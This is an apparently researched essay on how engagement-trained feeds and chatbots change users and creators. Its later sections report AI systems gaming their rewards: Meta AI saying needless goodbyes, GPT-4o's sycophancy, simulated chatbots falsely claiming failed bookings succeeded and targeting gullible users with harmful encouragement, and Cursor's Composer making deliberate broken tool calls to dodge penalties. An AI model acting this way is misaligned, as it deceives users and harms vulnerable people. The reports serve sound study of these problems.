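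### What X's feed did to political opinions

Experiments on real users can test whether exposure changes people, regardless of what the system has learned. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to its ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey. X was not involved in the study.

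Before the experiment, about three quarters of the participants used the ranked feed, the default, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of turning ranking off for the first group and on for the second. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, relative to participants who kept their original feed.

| Outcome | Ranking turned on | Ranking turned off |
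|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.140 | −0.055 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.111 | 0.035 |
| Belief that investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | 0.083 | 0.000 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | 0.123 | 0.007 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | 0.124 | 0.017 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | −0.004 | 0.002 |

Turning ranking on increased engagement and made people's opinions more conservative. These effects were statistically significant, whereas nothing in the other column was significant at the 5% level. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a combined effect of 0.124 means that a random person switched to the ranked feed has about a 53.5% chance of being more conservative than a random person who stayed on the chronological feed. On individual questions, the share who called the Trump investigations unacceptable rose from about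 20% to 25%, and the share with a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, rose from about 33% to 41%.

People didn't change their party allegiance or come to dislike the other party more. Opinions seemed to change mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

The ranked feed contained more political posts than the chronological one, and conservative posts gained the most, rising from 14.6% of posts to 17.1%. Posts from news organizations fell from 27% to 11%, while those from political activists rose from 22% to 27%. People whom the researchers switched to the ranked feed also began following more conservative activists.

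These new follows could explain why turning ranking off had so little effect. Someone who follows an activist because of the ranked feed will still see that activist's posts after switching to a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues found that the chronological feeds of the newly switched group would contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. The ranked feed had changed the pool of posts that both it and any chronological replacement would later draw from.

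This could also explain why the 2020 election experiments found no clear effect on attitudes, since the participants had spent years choosing accounts with the help of ranked feeds. But people who had chosen X's chronological feed may differ from those who kept the default in ways that affect how they respond. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics barely changed the results, but the researchers couldn't rule out differences in personality, such as a desire for control.

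The experiment is good evidence that a deployed feed can change what people think and whom they follow, but not that X's system learned to change people in order to raise its score. The researchers didn't test whether people with more conservative opinions became easier to predict or more responsive to the same posts. A system that simply promoted posts with many likes could have had the same effect if conservative activists were good at getting likes.

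### Changing hostility without changing engagement

A different experiment on X suggests that a feed can change people without gaining much from it. Before the 2024 US election, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans, 1,256 of whom completed the study (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). A browser extension reordered their ranked feeds as they loaded, again without X's help.

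A language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile, and these were about 11% of what participants normally saw. After three days with the usual feed, some participants had hostile posts pushed far down their feed for a week, while others had extra ones placed near the top. Each version had its own control group.

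| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure compared with controls | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, out of 100 | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while using the feed, out of 100 | −5.05 | +5.13 |

According to the researchers, the changes in warmth are about as large as those that occur in American society over three years. But the experiment can't show that the changes lasted, because participants answered the last survey the day after the week of reranking ended, and their feelings may have returned to normal soon afterwards. Both estimates are also imprecise, with confidence intervals from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the improvement and from 0.17 to 4.79 for the decline. The effects on anger and sadness appeared in surveys inside the feed but not in the final one, so they probably faded quickly.

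Gauthier and colleagues found that switching X's whole feed on or off had no effect on hostility between parties. Switching feeds changes many kinds of content at once, and the hostile posts may have increased too little to matter. Piccardi and colleagues changed exposure only to the posts they expected to have an effect, and nearly eliminated those posts for one group.

Neither version significantly changed time spent, visits, likes or reposts. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts did no better than moderate ones. If that holds in general, training for engagement would reward a feed for showing politics but not for making people dislike their opponents. Exposure would change people, as Russell's argument requires, but training would not teach the system to cause that change.

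The experiment was too small to settle this, however. By the sample-size formula used earlier, even the larger of the two comparisons could reliably detect only a change in engagement of at least about a fifth of a standard deviation, and platforms act on differences a hundred times smaller. People who saw more hostile posts liked 5.5% of posts, compared with 4.5% in their control group, and those who saw fewer liked 4.2%, compared with 5.0%. In both comparisons, the group that saw more hostile posts liked a larger share of posts. Both differences could easily be due to chance, but a platform with millions of users in each group would learn whether they were real.

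### Creators who adapt to the score

Feeds also change the people who make the posts. Viewers may not notice that a feed is influencing them, but creators can see their view counts and have good reason to find out what raises them.

After Facebook reorganized its feed around "meaningful social interactions" in 2018, one of BuzzFeed's most successful posts was a list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying". It received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant, at 30 points each, the comments would be worth as much as 480,000 likes. Hagey and Horwitz report that BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content, while its posts about animals and self-care did poorly. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic,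 so it had an interest in getting the formula changed.

Political parties adapted too. In an internal report from April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80% because of the new formula. Spanish parties told them that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to suit the platform.

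A change in what creators post adds to the effect of ranking. Suppose a feed is twice as likely to show a negative post as a positive one. If half of a party's posts are negative, negative posts make up 67% of the party's posts that its followers see. If the party then makes 80% of its posts negative, that share rises to 89% with no change to the ranking. Even in a chronological feed, the share would rise from 50% to 80%.

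The Polish estimate came from the party itself, which could blame Facebook for a choice it might have made anyway. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of American parties' posts, but the researchers said they couldn't establish what had caused the shift without seeing the algorithm. Shaw (2025), in *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, does attribute changes in users' behaviour to a 2018 Facebook update. They became more connected to like-minded people, and they engaged more with news that matched their views and with unreliable mainstream outlets relative to reliable ones. Publishers of such news therefore had more to gain, whether or not they noticed the reason.

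Creators can also adapt in ways that benefit readers. In December 2013 and August 2014, Facebook changed its feed to favour high-quality news over uninformative posts. Garz and Szucs (2023) studied how German newspapers changed their Facebook posts in response. The concentration of political viewpoints within each newspaper's posts fell by about half a standard deviation, so readers of any one paper saw a wider range of views.

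#### Why a platform might reward virality

*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2025), by the economists Yi Chen, Fei Li and Marcel Preuss, models how an advertising platform would use viewers' attention to motivate creators. In the model, creators work harder if they expect a larger audience, and the quality of a post is the creator's ability multiplied by their effort. Each viewer cares about one topic and will stop paying attention if the feed isn't worth their time. The platform tries to show as many ads as it can without losing viewers or creators.

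Suppose a talented football commentator will spend a whole day on a video only if 10,000 people will see it, but just 6,000 people on the platform care about football. The platform can make up the difference by also showing the video to 4,000 people who don't. Those 4,000 get slightly worse feeds, but the 6,000 fans get a better video and will tolerate more ads. In the model, the most profitable feed shows highly able creators' work to people outside their topic in this way, especially when the topic is popular. It shows moderately able creators' work only to people interested in their topic, and excludes the least able creators.

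Compared with a feed designed for everyone's welfare, moderately able creators work too hard and viewers spend too much time on the platform. If ads are valuable enough, paying creators money solves part of the problem, because the platform no longer needs to reward them by showing their work to uninterested people.

This is a theory, and it assumes that the platform knows exactly how good every post is. Creators in the model choose only how hard to work, while their topics stay fixed, so the theory could explain why a football commentator edits more carefully, but not why a Polish party became more negative.

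#### A slower search over new content

A feed can show only posts that exist. When creators drop what fails and make more of what succeeds, they change which posts are available to it. Creators and the feed together form a slower search, in which creators produce variations and the feed's users determine which ones spread.

A rule from animal breeding gives a rough idea of how strong this effect could be. Suppose the responses that posts get follow a bell curve, creators abandon the worse half of their posts each week, and new posts imitate the better half and inherit 30% of its advantage. The better half is on average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the average post improves by 0.24 standard deviations a week. In the earlier calculation, with a correlation of 0.3, the feed's pick from a million posts was 1.46 standard deviations above average. On these assumptions, the average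 post would reach that level in about six weeks, and the feed could still pick the best of the new posts.

Real creators would improve less steadily, since they run out of ideas, copy the wrong features of a hit and compete for the same attention. Someone who posts once a day gets only 365 trials a year, each affected by luck. But millions of creators search at the same time and can see one another's successes. They can also speed up the search by reasoning about why a post succeeded, which a system that learns only from responses can't do. The score still comes from engagement, so if angry comments raise the score, creators will get better at provoking them.

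An A/B test of a new scoring formula largely misses this process, because creators keep writing for the feed most of their audience sees, as they did during the 2020 election experiments. The effect appears after launch, and correcting it can take years. Peretti complained to Facebook in autumn 2018. In spring 2020 the company reduced the formula's boost for posts likely to attract comments and reshares as they passed from user to user, but only for civic and health information. Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change if it reduced engagement much, and Facebook didn't announce wider tests of a similar fix for political posts until August 2021.

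## What feeds show about chatbots and generated media

A company that trains a chatbot on users' reactions both creates the replies and selects which kinds to favour, while a feed selects from posts that creators make. Software can now also generate the pictures and videos that a feed shows. Feeds are a useful guide to chatbots and generated media only where the conditions that made feed ranking work still hold.

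### The conditions that feeds meet

Platforms could run an enormous number of trials, see most responses within seconds and tell which item had caused which response. A bad recommendation did them almost no harm. They also started with a huge pool of posts that other people had made, usually for free.

| Condition | Social feed | Chatbot | Feed of generated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many trials | Hundreds of items per user per day | Fewer replies, and few explicit reactions | As many as people will watch |
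| Quick responses | Seconds | Seconds for a chat, hours for a long task | Seconds |
| Clear link from item to response | Usually | Often unclear, since a reaction may concern the whole conversation | Usually |
| Cheap failures | A swipe | From a dull answer to dangerous advice | A swipe, plus the cost of making the video |
| Ready-made pool | Up to billions of posts | None | Only the videos already made |

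Explicit reactions to chatbots are much rarer than likes on a feed. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta AI attach a heart to about 0.1% of its messages. Measuring a rate this low takes about ten times as many messages as a 1% rate would for the same relative precision.

It is also harder to tell what a reaction refers to. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe in *CharacterFlywheel* how Meta trains chatbots that play characters on Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. They found that users often ignore a useful clarifying question and then give a thumbs-up to the final answer. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore scores long answers above clarifying questions, even when the question made the good answer possible.

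A company can try fewer versions when failures are serious. *SAGE* (2026) describes the tuning of Ash, a mental health chatbot whose developers test new versions of its standing instructions on live users. They try only one to three versions at a time, all reviewed by clinicians, and first reject any that do worse on tests of safety or flattery. They judge the rest mainly by how many users return the next day, because the system logs this automatically, whereas users have to fill in a depression questionnaire. Ash users who engage more tend to improve more. But people who are already improving may find it easier to keep using an app, so this doesn't show that a version which brings more people back also helps them improve.

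### Choosing among drafts

A conversation does provide one plentiful signal, which is whether the user writes back after each reply. Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, used this signal in 2023 to select replies much as a feed selects posts. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) had a language model write four drafts of each reply. A much smaller model scored the drafts, and the user saw the highest-scoring one.

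The researchers trained three versions of the scoring model on past conversations. The first counted a reply as good if the user kept talking, the second if the user didn't press the button for a different reply, and the third only if both were true. In a 30-day test on new users, they compared the chatbot using each version with the same chatbot without a scoring model.

| What the scoring model predicted | Conversation length | Users who came back on day 30 |
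|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

If Chai had chosen among the three chatbots by conversation length, it would have picked the one that brought back the fewest users. The retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so chance could explain part of the difference. Irvine and colleagues wanted to improve retention but call it challenging and expensive to measure, since each group has to keep the same chatbot for the whole month.

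These effects are far larger than the tenths of a percent that a new ranking model adds to a mature feed. But the comparison chatbot had no selection, so the experiment is more like introducing ranking than improving it. The underlying language model was also weak by today's standards, which left more room for a scoring model to help.

Choosing each Chai reply from 16 drafts instead of four made conversations about 14% longer, but writing the drafts took four times as much computation. Each extra second of waiting shortened conversations by about 3%. The company stayed with four drafts, which limits selection to 2 bits per reply, compared with about 10 for a feed that chooses from 1,000 posts.

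### When training changes the replies themselves

A company can get around this limit by training the language model on the winning drafts. Suppose the language model writes four drafts, a scoring model picks the best, and training makes the language model write replies like the winners. Its next four drafts will then score higher on average. If the model copied the winners perfectly, its replies after ten rounds would score as well as the best of 4¹⁰, or about a million, drafts from the original model, even though it never wrote more than four at once. A feed would need about a million posts to select as strongly.

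All of this selection is for the predicted score. If scores had a correlation of 0.3 with users' real responses, the million-draft reply would represent only 3.8 bits of selection for the real response, as in the earlier feed example. The figure could easily be lower, because training may produce replies unlike any that users have reacted to, and the scoring model has no data on such replies.

Han and colleagues trained three versions of Meta AI on a combination of three scores, much as a feed's formula combines scores to rank posts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7, safety had 0.3, and the predicted probability of a heart had 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. They then tested the three versions on live users.

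| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one in the training data. The most heavily trained version of the chatbot began saying goodbye for no reason, including several times in a row to someone typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. This is *reward hacking*, raising the score in a way the designers didn't intend.

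But the goodbyes can't account for most of the gain. If a goodbye doubles the chance of a heart, using it in an extra 2.1% of replies raises the number of hearts by only about 2%. The rest of the 28% must have come from other changes, probably the more cheerful tone the researchers also noticed. Some users may well have preferred that tone, though the fall in helpfulness suggests they also got worse answers.

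The scoring model had looked very reliable beforehand. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But the company hadn't trained any of those versions to raise the score, so the correlation couldn't show what would happen once it trained one to do so.

Nie and colleagues saw a scoring model fail more completely. Between July 2024 and April 2025 they launched eight versions of Meta's character chatbots, and seven increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the chatbots and 19.4% in the amount of use per user. With the other version, version 12, the amount of use fell by 2.9%, even though a scoring model trained on user conversations rated its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50% to 65%.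 The team now treats a very high win rate as a warning and tries to keep it below 65%.

They also made paid annotators' comparisons the main source of reward, and used predictions of what users would do only to choose training examples. Annotators are slower and more expensive than users, but the company can control which replies they compare and what they look for.

A chatbot can also pick up habits from its own earlier replies. Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the scoring model so that it couldn't reward them, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps because the chatbot was imitating the style of earlier turns in the conversation. The team therefore had to clean up the training conversations as well.

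### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of what happened.

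The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, so nobody can say how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings alone.

Offline tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy before launch. It trusted the users over the testers and released the model.

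The A/B test may have measured users' reactions accurately, but it had the same weakness as a short test of a feed. If a chatbot praises someone's plan to quit their job, they can press thumbs-up long before they find out whether the plan was any good. In this case, the human judges were closer to the truth than the recorded outcomes.

OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That aim is sensible but brings back the slow-feedback bottleneck. The company's more immediate remedies depend on judgement. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block launches over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good.

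OpenAI undid the update much faster than Facebook revised its 2018 formula. It changed the chatbot's standing instructions within three days of the full release, and restoring the old model took about another 24 hours. Publishers and political parties had changed what they posted to suit Facebook's 2018 formula, so returning to the earlier formula wouldn't have brought back the kind of posts they made before. ChatGPT's replies all came from the model, so OpenAI could restore the old behaviour by restoring the old model.

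### Targeting the users who reward it

Sycophancy towards everyone is fairly easy to notice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on ratings could produce harmful behaviour that only a few users would see. Language models played the users and gave a chatbot thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

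In one setting, the chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users resembled therapy patients who wanted to do something harmful, such as use drugs. They gave good ratings to encouragement, and the chatbot learned to provide it. The chatbot had already been through safety training, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

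The researchers then made most of the therapy users give sensible ratings. Even when only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize those users from descriptions of their personalities. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This still happened when the descriptions didn't say the users were gullible.

A company would struggle to detect this behaviour from averages. Suppose a new model gets 50% more thumbs-ups from 2% of users by encouraging their worst impulses, while the other 98% notice no difference. Total thumbs-ups rise by 1%, which looks like an ordinary successful launch.

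Standard tests didn't reliably find it either. The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language. Mixing in ordinary safety training data improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the false claims of success, but the chatbot learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

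These experiments show what training can do when some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users would reward them. The researchers wrote the rules for the simulated ratings, and they concede that one setting, in which harmful actions usually turned out well for the user, was unrealistic. The targeting result makes this limitation less serious, because the method needs only a small minority of users who reward harmful replies.

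Feeds also tailor what they show to each person, but to encourage a particular person's drug use, a feed would need an existing post that did so. A chatbot can write the message for that person and use what they have just said. It also doesn't need long-horizon training to do this. The conversations in these experiments lasted one or two turns, and when the researchers tried horizons of up to ten, training became unstable and the harm didn't increase much.

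Williams and colleagues think paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way, because a chatbot usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it. It can still learn tricks that work on most annotators, but it can't identify the gullible ones. Meta's use of annotators for its character chatbots therefore has an advantage besides cleaner data.

### Users with work to do

Some AI products work much more like a feed. *InitGen* (2026) describes an assistant that writes suggestions for starting a conversation. Separate software filters and ranks them, users click on the ones they like, and the company updates the model every day. As with a feed, the company gets no clicks on suggestions it doesn't display.

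Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has an even faster loop. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which they can accept with one key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) says the model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Collecting responses to a new version and preparing for the next training step takes one and a half to two hours.

A simplified version of their reward gives 0.75 points for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one they reject and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

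0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by staying silent when the chance is below 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted 28% more of those it did make. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before with a fifth fewer interruptions. A feed that counts only engagement has no similar reason to show less.

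Cursor also trains Composer, an agent that carries out larger coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues' *Improving Composer through real-time RL* reports that a full cycle of collecting responses, training and checking takes about five hours. In an A/B test, the number of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Edit survival is a better measure of value than a heart, because programmers have a reason to remove code that doesn't work. But code with a security flaw can also survive because nobody has noticed the flaw yet.

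Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Cursor originally discarded examples with incorrect tool calls, so Composer learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to ask unnecessary questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and corrected the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed with users who have work to finish than in a simulated test. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. But both tricks worked because the reward left something out, and people had to find the problem. The users' impatience helps mainly by making failures easier to see.

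Feedback will slow down as agents take on longer jobs. Users now respond to Composer's suggested edits within about an hour, but the company expects future agents to work for several hours before anyone checks the result. Each response will be more informative because the user will be judging finished work, but there will be fewer responses, and it will be harder to tell which of the agent's many steps made the result good or bad.

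### Generated media in feeds

On its July 2026 earnings call, Meta said its new image and video models would give its apps a third source of content, after posts from friends and posts from creators whom users don't follow. Zuckerberg predicted that this "nearly infinite universe" of personalized content would make the apps much more engaging, but the rise in Instagram sessions that Meta reported on the same call came from better ranking.

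An infinite pool of generated posts may add less selection than one might expect. In the earlier calculation, making the pool a thousand times larger added only about one bit of selection when predictions were mediocre. Generated posts would matter more if they were better on average than people's posts, or if a company trained the generator on viewers' responses so that the average kept improving.

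Making a different video for each viewer would also remove two of a feed's advantages. The platform would have no record of how other people responded to the video, so it would have to judge the video by its general features, as it does with a new upload. Each video would also cost money. If a 20-second clip cost one cent, an hour of clips would cost $1.80 per viewer, and making 1,000 candidates for each place in the feed would raise that to $1,800. For now, platforms will probably do better by showing each generated clip to many people, as they do with ordinary videos.

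Meta has had a feed of AI-generated videos since September 2025. Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) said the feed would become more personalized over time and let people remix what they saw, but gave no measure of how well it worked. Sora, OpenAI's app for making and sharing AI videos, reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), but OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the app.

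Sora's monthly downloads fell from 3.3 million in November 2025 to 1.1 million in February 2026, according to estimates in Critical Playground's *Sora Shutdown Signals Limits of AI Video*. Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026) reports that the app still averaged 4.7 million monthly users in March. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* says daily users peaked at around a million and soon fell by more than half, while Sora lost roughly $1 million a day. That would be more than $2 a day for each remaining daily user, though some of the loss may have come from other uses of the model.

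Most people didn't keep coming back to Sora, despite its novelty and large supply of generated video. Generated videos could still do well on Instagram, where they would compete with all other content and appear only when the ranking model scored them highly. To find out, a platform would need to add them to the candidate pool for a random group of users and compare that group with everyone else.

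The closest thing to such a test comes from Meta's character chatbots. Letting users ask for pictures raised the regularity of use by 1.7% in a seven-day test. The next version, which could add pictures unprompted, gained another 2.1%, but it also included other improvements. These effects are substantial by the standards of feed experiments, but the pictures supplemented text conversations.

Advertising may use people's responses to guide AI generation sooner than ordinary feeds do. Meta said that more than nine million small businesses used at least one of its AI tools for making ads, and that a new tool would help advertisers use an ad's results to design the next one. An advertiser can afford several versions if one sells more, and a sale is a clearer outcome than a few extra seconds of viewing.

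### Which lessons carry over

Chatbots will probably develop differently from feeds because their users give fewer explicit reactions, many people pay for them to get work done, and developers now test and train against flattery. A feed funded by advertising stands to lose less than a paid chatbot when someone spends an enjoyable hour on it but gets nothing useful.

Sparse feedback may not remain much of an obstacle, though. Chai got a signal from nearly every reply without asking for ratings. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) tried to infer from people's mouse and eye movements which answers they preferred. Its 1,336 conversations with 59 paid participants are far too few to show how well this would work in a product, but a website could record mouse movements from every user.

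Payment helps most where users can check the result, as programmers often can. A subscriber who wants company or reassurance may judge a chatbot by how it makes them feel. In Meta's test, the largest gains in hearts came from role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Training against flattery also works only for the kinds of flattery that developers think to test. OpenAI had no test for flattery in April 2025, and standard tests did not detect the targeting in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

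The lesson about proxies therefore applies to chatbots almost unchanged, and chatbot developers have less excuse for being surprised by it than Facebook had in 2018.

Estimates of the strength of feed ranking apply much less well to chatbots. A ranking model that overrates angry posts can only show more of the angry posts people have written, while a chatbot trained on the same mistake can produce replies that hardly anyone would have written. Engineers have also had nearly 20 years to improve feeds but only a few to train chatbots on user reactions, so the small gains from new ranking models are a poor guide to how much chatbots could still gain from such training.
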